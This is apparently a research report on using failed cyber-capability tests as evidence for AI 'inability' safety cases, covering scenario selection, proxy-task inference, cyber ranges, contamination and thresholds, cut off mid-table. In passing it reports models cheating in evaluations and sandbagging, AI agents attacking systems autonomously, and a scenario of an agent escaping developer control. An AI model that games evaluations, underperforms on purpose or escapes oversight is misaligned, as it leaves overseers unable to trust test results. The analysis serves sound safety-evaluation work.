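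There is some evidence against putting too much weight on volume. In the nine scenarios that Murray and colleagues modelled, the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest source of change. The reasons given included the risk of being caught and a lack of infrastructure, neither of which a better model removes. However, language models standing in for experts supplied the estimates for eight of the nine scenarios. In the one scenario that human experts also assessed, they expected much larger increases in risk, in places more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

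A developer could deal with much of this by adding claims about cost and volume to the safety case. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest suitable measurements, including how long a model takes compared with a person and how well it can repeat a task across many targets.

### When the model is the attacker

Goemans and colleagues left out attacks by AI systems acting on their own because such capabilities were speculative in 2024. In May 2026, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts, and AISI's other cyber range, which no model had previously completed, in 3 of 10. The networks were small and undefended, and the model started with access to them, so these results fall well short of showing that it could break into a well-run company. But agents also attacked real systems during evaluations in 2026,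 and leaving this kind of attack out as speculative is no longer reasonable.

The template's risk models start with a human attacker, so they do not transfer easily to an AI system acting alone. Their budgets don't transfer either, since what an agent can spend depends on the computing power and accounts it can reach. An agent inside a company may already have passwords and permissions, so its easiest attack may be one that an outside novice could not begin. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes agents as combining the threats posed by insiders and outsiders, and treats the infrastructure that hosts an AI system as a possible target. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes a more extreme scenario, in which an agent escapes its developer's control and accumulates computing power, money and labour.

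Inability is in one respect easier to argue for autonomous attacks than for misuse, because a model acting alone has nobody to make up for its weaknesses. The model in the three-step example can do only the last step, so it can't carry out the attack by itself, but it makes a non-expert twenty times as likely to succeed. A developer could therefore have a good inability argument for autonomous attacks and a bad one for misuse, or the reverse if it gave a modest model very broad permissions.

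A case about attacks by the system itself also needs different evidence. Goemans and colleagues consider sandbagging less relevant to a case that deals strictly with misuse. It matters more when the system being tested is also the suspected attacker. If that system is capable, the developer also needs to know how likely it is to attack. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that assessments of loss of control should cover whether systems have such capabilities, how often they use them, and why.

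### Other ways to choose

Two research groups have published methods of selecting scenarios that do not start from the easiest attack.

| Source | Basis for selection | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Goemans and colleagues | Least sophisticated capabilities that could cause unacceptable harm | One worked example, with others left to the developer |
| Rodriguez and colleagues | How common and severe an attack is, and how much AI is likely to help | Seven types of attack, including phishing, malware and attacks on unknown flaws |
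| Murray and colleagues | Past frequency, realism and expected uplift, with near-duplicates removed | Nine combinations of attacker, target and method, from amateur phishing to state espionage |

Rodriguez and colleagues drew on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. After choosing the types of attack, they used incident data and expert interviews to find the bottlenecks, the stages that require the most time, effort or expertise from attackers. They then looked for tests of those stages. In the three-step example, this method would lead the developer to the step that the easiest-first method misses, where non-experts succeed only 2% of the time.

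The nine SaferAI scenarios only partially support the easiest-first premise. The largest estimated increase in risk from late-2025 AI was in phishing by amateurs, the lowest level of attacker considered. Otherwise, Murray and colleagues found no clear relation between an attacker's skill and the increase in risk. If their estimates are roughly right, a developer cannot assume that the added risk declines steadily as attackers become more skilled.

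Choosing scenarios by history can also miss attacks that a model would make possible for the first time. Murray and colleagues removed unrealistic combinations, such as amateurs attacking critical infrastructure, which amateurs are generally unable to do. Goemans and colleagues worked through a scenario close to this one. An inability argument is supposed to show that a model will not make such attacks possible, so a developer can't leave them out just because they are impossible today. Murray and colleagues acknowledge a related difficulty, that a relative increase can't be calculated when the current number of attacks is zero. Their companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), also looks for previously impossible scenarios that language models might enable.

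*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* recommends breaking thresholds into components that developers can monitor together and link to several scenarios. A developer could then ask which attacks each skill a model gains would make easier, without needing a perfect list of scenarios at the start.

All of this takes more work than testing the easiest attack. For a single ransomware scenario, Murray and colleagues needed about 50 estimates from each expert in each round, and they approached 43 experts to recruit nine. They say covering a larger share of total cyber risk would take many more scenarios. A developer with limited time can still sensibly begin with the easiest attack, because if the model enables it, the inability argument fails and no further tests are needed. Otherwise, the developer still has to test the harder attacks in which the model might supply the one skill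 attackers lack.

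## Proxy tasks: what a failed test shows

After choosing its attack scenarios, a developer needs a safe proxy test for each one that is no harder than the attack itself. This condition is hard to check because it concerns models that can carry out the attack, and a developer making an inability argument believes its own model can't.

### Which way the inference runs

It is easy to confuse two statements about a test:

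- A model capable of the real attack would pass the test.
- A model that passes the test could carry out the real attack.

An inability claim needs a proxy task that any dangerous model would pass, even if some harmless models would pass too. A quiz on basic security terms may meet this requirement, since almost any model able to break into a company would know the terms. Failing the quiz would be good evidence of inability, though passing would mean little because many harmless models would also pass. A simulated network with exceptionally strong defences may not meet the requirement. Any model that broke into it would be dangerous, but a model that failed might still be able to break into an ordinary company.

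The common complaint that tests are easier than real attacks matters mostly when someone calls a model dangerous because it passed. A developer who relies on a failed test to show that a model is incapable should worry about ways the test is harder than the attack.

Goemans and colleagues accept proxy tasks that resemble the steps of an attack or otherwise predict success at those steps. This standard is too weak if "predict" only means "correlate with". In an invented example, 20 of 100 models can carry out a certain attack, and a developer can choose between two tests.

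| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Capable models that pass | 10 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Incapable models that pass | 0 of 80 | 40 of 80 |
| Correlation between passing and being capable | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| Capable models among those that fail | 10 of 90 | 0 of 40 |

Test A has the higher correlation, but half of the dangerous models fail it, and the developer would wrongly clear those ten. With Test B, the developer would clear no dangerous models but would get 40 false alarms. Each false alarm could delay a release or lead to unnecessary safeguards, so developers have a commercial reason to prefer Test A.

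A correlation can also come from general ability. Newer models tend to be better than older ones at both writing poetry and finding software flaws, so poetry scores might have predicted hacking ability well in the past. A developer could break that pattern by training a model on a lot of code and very little poetry.

### How much a failure should change the estimate

No real test catches every capable model, so a failure lowers the probability that the model is capable without reducing it to zero. Bayes' theorem gives the size of the change:

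P(capable | fail) = P(fail | capable) × P(capable) ÷ P(fail)

Here P(capable) is the probability before the test, and P(fail) is the overall chance of a failure, counting both capable and incapable models.

Suppose that before the test there is a 30% chance that the model is capable. A capable model fails the test 20% of the time, and an incapable one fails 99% of the time. (These numbers are also invented.) Out of 1,000 such models, 300 are capable and 60 of those fail, while 700 are incapable and 693 of those fail. So 60 of the 753 failing models are capable, and a model that fails the test still has about an 8% chance of being capable.

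If a capable model fails 60% of the time instead, 180 of the 873 failing models are capable, or about 21%. The test report would show the same failure in both cases.

The failure rate of incapable models matters less here. If they failed only half the time, 60 of 410 failing models would be capable, or about 15%. The starting probability matters a lot. If it were 70% instead of 30%, with the original failure rates, a model that failed would still have a 32% chance of being capable. A developer might reasonably start at 70% for a new model whose predecessor had nearly managed the attack.

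It is hard to measure how often a model that can carry out the real attack would fail the proxy test. The direct way is to run the test on models that have already carried out the attack, but there are few of those, and more would be undesirable. A developer could instead give the test to professionals who do such work legally. If they often fail, the test is probably harder than the job, or tests something else. But people and models fail for different reasons, so a capable model could still fail a test that every professional passes.

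### Ten tasks with one weak setup

A developer might hope to solve this problem with more tasks. If a capable model failed each of ten tasks 60% of the time, and those failures were independent, it would fail all ten only 0.6% of the time. If an incapable model failed all ten 90% of the time, ten failures would lower the probability that the tested model is capable from 30% to 0.3%.

Suppose the scaffold has a fault, such as deleting the model's notes when they get too long. One capable model in five can't work around the fault and fails every task. The other four fail each task half the time. A capable model still has a 60% chance of failing any single task, but its chance of failing all ten is now 20%. After ten failures, the probability that the model is capable is about 9%, roughly 30 times the earlier figure. Adding another hundred tasks to the same setup would not reduce the 20%, but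 running the same ten tasks with a different scaffold might.

Tasks can share other weaknesses, including a missing tool, a short time limit, a faulty grading program or a reliance on obscure puzzles. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), testers gave a coding model from Meta only basic Bash and Python tools in every test where it had to act. The report acknowledges that many real tasks depend on specialised software, such as tools for taking programs apart, as well as on memory and planning. A model that could attack real systems with those tools might have failed many of the tests because it lacked them.

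The report rated the model's cyber risk "moderate" because the model performed no better than other open models. One scenario the report was meant to address was the automated compromise of a well-protected corporate network. Capture-the-flag tasks are much easier than that, which strengthens the developer's case, because a model that can't do them probably can't carry out the whole attack. The restriction on tools weakens the case, and the comparison with other open models helps only if those models are safe.

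### Four kinds of test

Cyber tests range from written questions to simulated companies. The last column of the table gives a reason a capable model could fail each kind.

| Kind of test | What it includes | What it usually omits | Why a capable model could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question set | Knowledge of security | Any action | It would look the answer up during a real attack |
| Capture-the-flag task | One or a few skills, used on a small system | Long chains of steps, defenders | The puzzle is harder or stranger than a typical real flaw |
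| Real-vulnerability benchmark | Flaws in actual software | What happens before and after the exploit | An attacker could have picked an easier flaw |
| Cyber range | Many connected steps across a network | Real users, human defenders | One blocked step stops the whole attempt |

Question sets are easy to run and useful for tracking changes during development, but *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* warns that they may not reflect an attacker's higher-level skills on their own. In an inability case, they are best used to rule out dangerous capability in very weak models. Even then, the developer has to show that an attacker needs the model to have memorized the knowledge being tested, since an agent with internet access could look it up.

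*Capture-the-flag tasks* require the model to act. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) acknowledges that single tasks usually isolate particular skills, but defends them as a proxy. It argues that well-chosen tasks use flaws that have occurred in real software, and that a series of tasks can imitate the structure of a longer attack. Its tests used Cybench, the set of 40 tasks mentioned earlier, which covers cryptography, web security, reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code), forensics and exploitation.

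Murray and colleagues also chose Cybench in December 2025, partly because they thought it could still measure stronger models than those of the time. Cybench is now mostly of historical interest. By May 2026, the best models were solving nearly all of the longest tasks in AISI's own set of self-contained exercises, and it would be surprising if a frontier model failed much of Cybench.

*Benchmarks on real vulnerabilities* avoid artificial puzzles. In BountyBench, a model has to detect, exploit or patch 40 flaws for which companies had offered outside researchers a reward. Murray and colleagues report scores of up to 12.5% for an agent built on OpenAI's o3. That is equivalent to five of the 40 flaws, and an attacker who doesn't care which product to attack needs only one. A low average therefore supports an inability claim about an assigned target much better than one about any target the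 attacker chooses.

*Cyber ranges* test whether a model can combine its skills. AISI used to adapt public capture-the-flag tasks, but began building ranges because those tasks were too simple and unrealistic and represented defensive monitoring poorly (Ghanem, 2025, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*). *AgentCyberRange* (2026) similarly argues that tests of isolated skills do not fully capture the step from finding flaws to breaking into a network. In its tests, frontier systems could exploit real web applications and make progress inside company-like networks, but were not yet reliable attackers on their own.

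Failure on a range is not stronger evidence of inability just because ranges are more realistic than the other tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that tests can understate risk when an AI system gets stuck at a point a person would easily get past. On a range with 30 steps, a model can get stuck at any of them, leaving the later steps untested. The range tests step 25 only if the model completes the first 24, whereas an isolated task could test that step directly.

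### The AI Security Institute's tests

AISI has built harder tests as models have improved, and its results are the longest public record of cyber tests that earlier models failed and later ones passed.

| Test | Design | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Apprentice capture-the-flag tasks | Self-contained exercises for people with some security experience | Success under 9% in 2023, about 50% in 2025 |
| Expert capture-the-flag tasks | Exercises requiring up to ten years of experience | No successes before April 2025; Claude Mythos Preview reached 73% in April 2026 |
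| The Last Ones | Weakly defended company network, 32 steps | Mythos Preview 3 of 10, a newer version 6 of 10, GPT-5.5 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Network with industrial control systems | Mythos Preview failed, the newer version 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | Hardened company network with no planted route | GPT-6.2 Astra 12 of 12, GPT-6 Astra 11 of 11 completed runs, GPT-5.6 Sol none |

The early figures for apprentices come from *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a release by DSIT, the government department that runs AISI. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives the expert score and the first range results. It also cautions that even expert tasks test only specific skills in isolation.

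**The Last Ones** begins with the model already inside a network of about 20 machines and ends with the theft of data. AISI estimates that it would take a human expert 20 hours. The first version of Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. A model can complete the attack despite a low average. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did so even though it reached only step 17 on average. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps. Later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so a model that has completed half the steps has done less than half the work.

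**Cooling Tower** shows how a true report of a failure can support a false conclusion. The range focuses on operational technology, the systems that run physical equipment such as pumps and turbines. Mythos Preview could not complete it in April 2026 because it got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of the network. As AISI noted, this failure didn't necessarily show that the model was bad at attacking the industrial part, though a developer might have concluded that it was unable to attack industrial systems. By May, a newer version of the same model had solved the whole range.

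AISI spent five months building the **Zero Energy** cyber range with the security company SpecterOps. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, but on 1 December 2026 AISI announced that two had. The range simulates a firm doing sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research systems. Its protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated computer for administrators and automated security software on individual machines, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*. The models had a network connection but no login details, and their goal was to gain administrative control of the research systems.

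GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, took a median of 15.4 hours and cost $168 per run, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated infrastructure problem ended a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra early. Both models treated the range as a research problem, forming hypotheses, designing experiments and building their own tools. AISI said it had not seen this behaviour in any of its earlier ranges.

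AISI had not planted a route to the goal in the Zero Energy range, and Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* says that reviewers from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber agency, found no complete route either. Until a model solved the range, a failure could have meant that the model was too weak or that the range was impossible. An impossible test can't support an inability claim, because even the most capable model would fail it. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures became good evidence about Sol's ability only when the Astra models succeeded.

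### Reading the caveats in reverse

Nearly all the published caveats about Zero Energy are reasons not to overstate what the Astra models can do. Anyone using Sol's failure as evidence of inability has to consider whether the same caveats are also reasons not to understate it.

| Condition | Compared with a real attack |
|---|---|
| A misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal systems from the start | Easier |
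| The range had no human or AI defenders responding to alerts | Easier |
| One Windows protection was off, and updates dated from before September 2026 | Easier than a fully updated network |
| The models had no internet access and no human help | Harder |
| The network had no real users and no neglected old systems | Harder, because there were fewer mistakes to exploit |
| Success meant reaching one narrow goal | Harder, if an attacker would settle for less |

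The first three conditions weaken the Astra results but strengthen the evidence from Sol's failure, because Sol could not solve the range even with a head start and nobody trying to stop it. The other three are reasons Sol might do better against a real company than in the test. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he also said that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, as Infosecurity Magazine reported. If so, a model could fail Zero Energy and still be able to break into many businesses.

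Help Net Security adds that AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. The range is therefore a proxy for attacks by the model alone, and Sol's failure is much weaker evidence about misuse by people who could do the parts Sol got wrong.

AISI ran the models with their safeguards disabled. An inability argument requires this, though it is a caveat for anyone assessing the danger from the public versions. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for Sol. A tester who used the public versions and counted refusals as failures might have concluded that Astra was the weaker model.

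The misconfigured router also shows that careful testers make mistakes when building a range. If a mistake opens an unintended route, a model may use it, and testers will notice when they examine the successful run, but a mistake that closes the only route makes every model fail, which looks exactly like inability. Testers who want to rely on a failure should first confirm that a person or another model can succeed in the same setup.

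### Sol and Astra on two kinds of test

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, published in September 2026 by the security testing company Irregular, allows a comparison of performance on isolated tasks and longer attacks. Irregular worked with OpenAI to test GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on three suites. The Atomic Challenges are 22 well-defined tasks that each test a particular skill. CyScenarioBench contains ten multi-stage attacks in which the model has to plan and recover from setbacks. FrontierCyber has 226 challenges on current, real software and hardware, with no planted flaws.

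| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic: network attack | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic: finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic: evading detection | 51% | 52% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber: Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber: Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber: Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber: Elite | 0% | 0% |

The two models look almost the same on isolated network attacks, but on Zero Energy one succeeded in every completed run and the other never did. This may be partly because small differences grow over a long chain of steps. A model that succeeds at each of 32 steps 94% of the time, with no retries, completes all 32 only 14% of the time. This calculation is simplified, since real models can retry. Zero Energy also required the models to work out what the steps were, whereas in a well-defined task the steps are given.

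Sol passed the network-attack test, so a developer could not have used the score to argue that Sol was unable to attack networks. A developer could have wrongly treated the score as proof that Sol could take over a hardened network alone. For an inability case, that is the safer mistake, because it would have led to unnecessary precautions against one kind of attack rather than to the release of a dangerous model as harmless.

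Someone who compared the models only on the isolated tests could still have missed the large differences between them on longer attacks. Sol's network attack score was six percentage points below the maximum, so Astra could score at most six points higher, however much better it was. A developer misled by these scores might have argued that Astra was about as good as Sol at network attacks and no better at evading detection, so anyone who accepted the release of Sol should accept Astra.

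An inability claim based on Zero Energy would have gone wrong in the other direction. A developer could fairly conclude from Sol's failures that Sol, in that setup, could not take over that kind of network alone, but not that it was too weak to give attackers dangerous help. Sol had succeeded in about a quarter of its attempts at long scenarios and solved 34 of the 226 challenges on real products. In the Bayesian calculation, failing Zero Energy is strong evidence that a model cannot take over hardened networks alone, because a model that could would rarely fail. But it is almost no evidence that a model cannot help a skilled criminal, since even a model capable of that might fail nearly every time.

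Astra's results could be misread in a similar way. Neither model solved an Elite challenge, and Irregular wrote that the capabilities it observed did not extend to successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". Less than three months later, AISI reported that Astra had repeatedly taken over a network that AISI called hardened. The findings are compatible because the Elite challenges concern particular products, while Zero Energy concerns a whole network. But a developer who had concluded from Irregular's finding that Astra cannot compromise hardened systems would have been wrong.

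Sol's FrontierCyber scores also raise a problem for the method of testing only the easiest attack. Irregular grouped the challenges by predicted difficulty, and Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones. The differences between its three scores are too small to mean much, but a developer who tested only the Easy challenges and saw Sol fail 86% of them would have had no reason to assume it would fail all the Hard ones.

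### Selection, contamination and saturation

How much a failed test shows depends partly on how the tasks were chosen. Goemans and colleagues worried about evaluators choosing tasks that a model happens to be bad at, but this can happen without any intent to cheat. Murray and colleagues looked for benchmarks that current models had not yet mastered, so that their risk estimates could cover stronger future models. This is sensible for forecasting, but in an inability case the same rule would remove the tasks the model can already do, and the developer would then report that the model failed most of the suite. To avoid this, a developer could settle the list of tasks before testing the model, or publish the results on the tasks it dropped.

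Contamination means that a model saw the test material in training. It usually raises scores, so it threatens an inability claim less than a claim of high capability. A model that has seen the answers and still fails is probably no better than its score. ExploitBench tests models on known flaws in V8, the software that runs web-page code in Chrome. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a post on a company blog, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports OpenAI's warning that earlier exposure to the old flaws may have inflated the perfect score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and recalled a different known one.

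Even if a developer attributes the 100% to memory and treats the 39% as the model's real ability, 39% on recent flaws in heavily tested software is still a lot of successful exploits. Remembering an old exploit also helps an attacker whose target has not installed the fix, so for some risk models the contaminated 100% is the relevant score.

Contamination is more dangerous in arguments that compare a new model with an older one, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss and o3. If the older model in such a comparison had memorised part of the test, its score would be too high, and the new model could appear weaker even if it were more capable.

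Cheating makes failed tests harder to interpret, as well as successful ones. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. If a model finds a shortcut instead of doing the task, testers have good reason not to count the run as a success. But if they count it as a failure, they risk concluding that the model could not solve the problem when it did not need to. To find out whether it can, they would have to close the shortcut and run the test again.

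Saturation, the point at which models solve nearly everything in a test, affects the argument most. AISI's set of self-contained exercises includes only six that would take an expert eight hours or more. In AISI's tests, Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth too once AISI removed a limit on how much text the model could process. Researchers can no longer use a saturated test to tell which of two strong models is better or how fast models are improving, so they replace it with a harder one. This is why AISI moved towards ranges with better defences.

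An inability case needs a test that every dangerous model would pass, even if the test doesn't separate strong models from each other. A saturated test may still serve this purpose well. When models pass it, the inability argument is failing for that kind of attack. A harder test can't restore the argument and can only support a narrower claim about harder attacks. A developer who kept replacing saturated tests could always find one that its latest model fails. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's developer could have replaced the network-attack tasks, where Sol scored 94%, with Zero Energy and truthfully reported a score of zero.

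## Thresholds: who sets the line and how

A test score supports an inability argument only if someone has decided which scores would be worrying. Developers and researchers use the word "threshold" for three different kinds of line:

- a tolerable level of harm, such as a maximum expected loss per year
- a described capability, such as bringing a non-expert up to the level of a security apprentice
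- a score on a particular set of tests

Testers can compare a result directly only with a threshold expressed as a score. But the score matters only because of the harm it is meant to indicate, so the developer has to explain how the score relates to that harm.

### From harm to capability to score

To get from a level of harm to a capability, a developer needs a model of how attacks cause losses. Murray and colleagues multiply four factors:

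expected annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 criminal groups each make 10 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. The expected loss is $10 million a year. If a government decides to tolerate $15 million, the success rate can rise to 3% if nothing else changes. The developer could then describe a capability that would push the rate above 3% and use that capability as the threshold.

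The condition that nothing else changes is a strong one. If a model lets each group make 20 attempts instead of 10, the expected loss reaches $20 million while the chance of success stays at 2%. A threshold based only on skill would not account for this increase. The starting figures are also partly guesses, because attackers say little about their failures and victims often don't disclose attacks.

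Goemans and colleagues avoid the calculation by starting from a described capability, a rise from one tier of attacker to a higher one. They still have to turn that description into a score. Their template allows either measuring how people in each tier perform on the tasks or asking experts to estimate how they would perform.

### Measuring people

Goemans and colleagues prefer experiments, but the developer would still have a sampling problem even if participants were as motivated as real attackers. In the earlier invented example, apprentices solved an average of 14 out of 40 discovery tasks. Suppose this average came from five people, who solved 8, 11, 14, 17 and 20. The 95% confidence interval for the average apprentice would then run from about 8 to 20, and the model in the example, which solved 8, would be at the low end of it.

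The developer also has to decide which apprentice sets the standard. Non-experts with the model solved 10 tasks, fewer than the average apprentice but more than the weakest of these five. If the weakest apprentice is good enough to work professionally, the model has already brought non-experts up to the level of a working apprentice. The average is therefore a lenient threshold for claiming that the model cannot raise anyone to a higher tier.

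Some benchmarks come with human results, but not for the relevant people. Cybench, for instance, gives times for the fastest human teams, which don't show how many apprentices would have solved each task. Experiments are practical only for the lower tiers. A developer can pay apprentices to sit a test but can't recruit a hostile state's hacking unit, so it has to rely on expert estimates for the top tiers.

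### Asking experts

Expert estimates are cheaper than experiments and can cover attackers whom nobody can test. The main evidence on how well such estimates work comes from two studies led by SaferAI. In both, experts estimated how much a model with a certain test result would help an attacker. The template calls for a slightly different estimate, of how well a certain type of attacker would do on the tests.

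Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, describe a pilot with a single question, about a hypothetical criminal group that has tricked its way into a large American company's systems and now needs working malware. Professional forecasters had put the group's chance of success without a language model at 25%. Experts saw five Cybench tasks in order of difficulty and, for each one, estimated the group's chance of success if that task were the hardest its model could solve. They had 15 minutes per task to read the task, make an estimate, discuss it and revise it.

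The researchers invited 20 experts and ended up with seven full participants, two of whom they excluded for misreading the question. The participants worked in two groups, whose final estimates were far apart.

| Hardest task the model can solve | Fastest human team | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28–29% | 25.5–30% |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 35–45% | 27–28% |
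| Unbreakable | 123 minutes | 32–45% | 30% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 244 minutes | 55–60% | 33% |
| Frog WAF | 330 minutes | 70–75% | 38% |

From the third task on, the published figures come from three people in Group A and two in Group B. Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so a model that can solve hard problems would help them a lot. Group B thought that writing real malware is messier than solving capture-the-flag tasks, which are tidy, isolated puzzles. This repeats the earlier dispute about proxy tasks, which the experts' numerical estimates did not settle.

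The disagreement has a large effect on the threshold. If the developer decides that a 50% chance of success is unacceptable, a model crosses the line by Group A's estimates when it can solve the four-hour task. By Group B's estimates, even a model that solved all five tasks would still count as unable. A developer could get either answer by choosing which experts to invite. Group A's line is the better one to use, because an inability argument has to hold even if the more worried experts are right.

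The pilot had other weaknesses. Some participants felt pushed to raise their estimate with each new task because the tasks got harder. Participants also disagreed about whether "can solve" meant solving a task once or every time. One participant's estimate for the easiest task fell from 75% before the discussion to 30% after it, which suggests a misunderstanding more than a change of mind about hacking.

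In the later study, on ransomware attacks against small companies, Murray and colleagues gave nine experts much more time. For each factor and each level of AI ability, the experts gave a best guess, a highest and lowest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay within that range. They then discussed their reasons in a workshop and estimated again. The experts agreed much more closely on probabilities than on quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage done. For quantities, the spread of estimates grew as the tasks got harder, so the estimates were least reliable for the most capable models.

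The researchers also checked whether experts whose estimates were far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as people might when they know their peers disagree. The correlation averaged 0.38 and ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, so some were apparently confident even when their estimates were far from the average. One expert gave the same estimate for every level of AI ability, and another gave a value three times lower than the baseline, which would mean that criminals do worse with AI.

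Some studies have used language models in place of human experts. Murray and colleagues used simulated experts for most of their scenarios. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) reran both SaferAI studies with panels of language models. On the pilot's questions, a panel based on GPT-5.1 differed from Group A by 5 percentage points on average, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6 points.

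This shows that the panel could imitate one group of experts, but not that the group was right. Lorenz and Fritz also had the panels predict the benchmark scores of AI agents, and the predictions were accurate, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.98 for the two leading models tested. But predicting one score from others is easier to check, and probably easier to do, than predicting the success of real attacks from scores. Agreement within a panel is not strong evidence of accuracy either. In the ransomware study, simulated experts based on the same model differed by only 0.5 points on average after discussion, while the same persona running on different models still differed by 4.4.

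Simulated panels are more useful for finding bad questions. In the ransomware study, the briefing gave 30% as the share of victims who pay and $550,000 as the average payment among those who do. Most of the simulated experts multiplied the two figures when they should have started from $550,000. Lorenz and Fritz found the mistake by reading the panels' reasoning, reworded the question and got answers much closer to those of the human experts. A developer could test its questions this way before taking up human experts' time.

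### The developers' own lines

OpenAI defines its two cyber thresholds, High and Critical, as capabilities. A model reaches a threshold by meeting either of its two conditions. The conditions refer to "zero-days", which are flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about. The wording of High comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience*, and OpenAI restated Critical in September 2026.

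| Threshold | Condition | What testers could count | What they would have to define |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Develops "working zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems" | Working exploits against a chosen set of systems | "Well-defended", and how many successes are enough |
| High | Can "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites | Results of people working with and without the model | "Meaningfully" |
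| Critical | Finds and exploits zero-days "of all severity levels" in many hardened critical systems, with no human help | The number of systems exploited | "Many" and "hardened" |
| Critical | Devises and carries out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" from a high-level goal | Completed attacks on a cyber range | "Novel" and "hardened" |

The two conditions about zero-days are the easiest to turn into scores. A developer could choose 20 systems, have outside experts confirm that they are hardened, and announce before testing that five successes count as "many". OpenAI has not published such a number. It classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical based on benchmarks and expert-led assessments, in which Astra found new flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and combined them into working attacks. These findings are serious, but readers can't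 tell how much weaker they would have had to be for Astra to stay below the threshold.

To claim inability, the developer has to show that the model meets neither condition. The second condition for High is the hardest to exclude because it concerns the help a model gives people, which no automated test can settle alone. OpenAI's thresholds are higher than the template's in some respects. A model that turned a data analyst into a mediocre hacker of neglected systems would count as giving uplift under the template, but might meet neither condition for High.

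Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches the High threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a model that reaches the Critical threshold also needs safeguards during development. OpenAI sometimes acts before confirming that a model has reached a threshold. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said that it was tightening security around Astra because it could not rule out Critical capability. Twenty-five days later, it concluded that Astra had reached that level.

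Google DeepMind uses two thresholds, a critical capability level and a lower alert threshold that should give warning before a model reaches the critical level. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model reached the critical level for cyber uplift if it cut the cost of high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more. Testers could at least try to measure that by comparing what people spend on the same task with and without the model. The September 2025 version replaced the figure with enough uplift to cause additional harm on a severe scale, which is closer to what people care about but harder to measure in a test.

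The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had no formal cyber threshold, so a developer had no line to translate into a score. They listed cyber operations as a capability to keep investigating.

None of these companies states what probability of serious harm it would consider unacceptable. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage, but it sets no limit on the probability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) graded the published frameworks of 12 companies, and every company scored below 25% on defining the risk it would tolerate. The frameworks often used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable criteria. The grades apply to written commitments, so a company may do better or worse in practice.

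Companies therefore write their own thresholds and judge whether their models have reached them. California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer breaks its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues say it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A company may face more legal risk if it publishes a precise score than if it gives a vague description. But outsiders would notice if the company later weakened a precise threshold.

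### How many failures are enough

Even with a clear threshold, a few failed runs say surprisingly little about a model's success rate. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each independent run, its chance of failing *n* runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest success rate that *n* failures leave open, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For ten runs this gives 26%.

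| Runs, all failed | Highest success rate still possible at 95% confidence |
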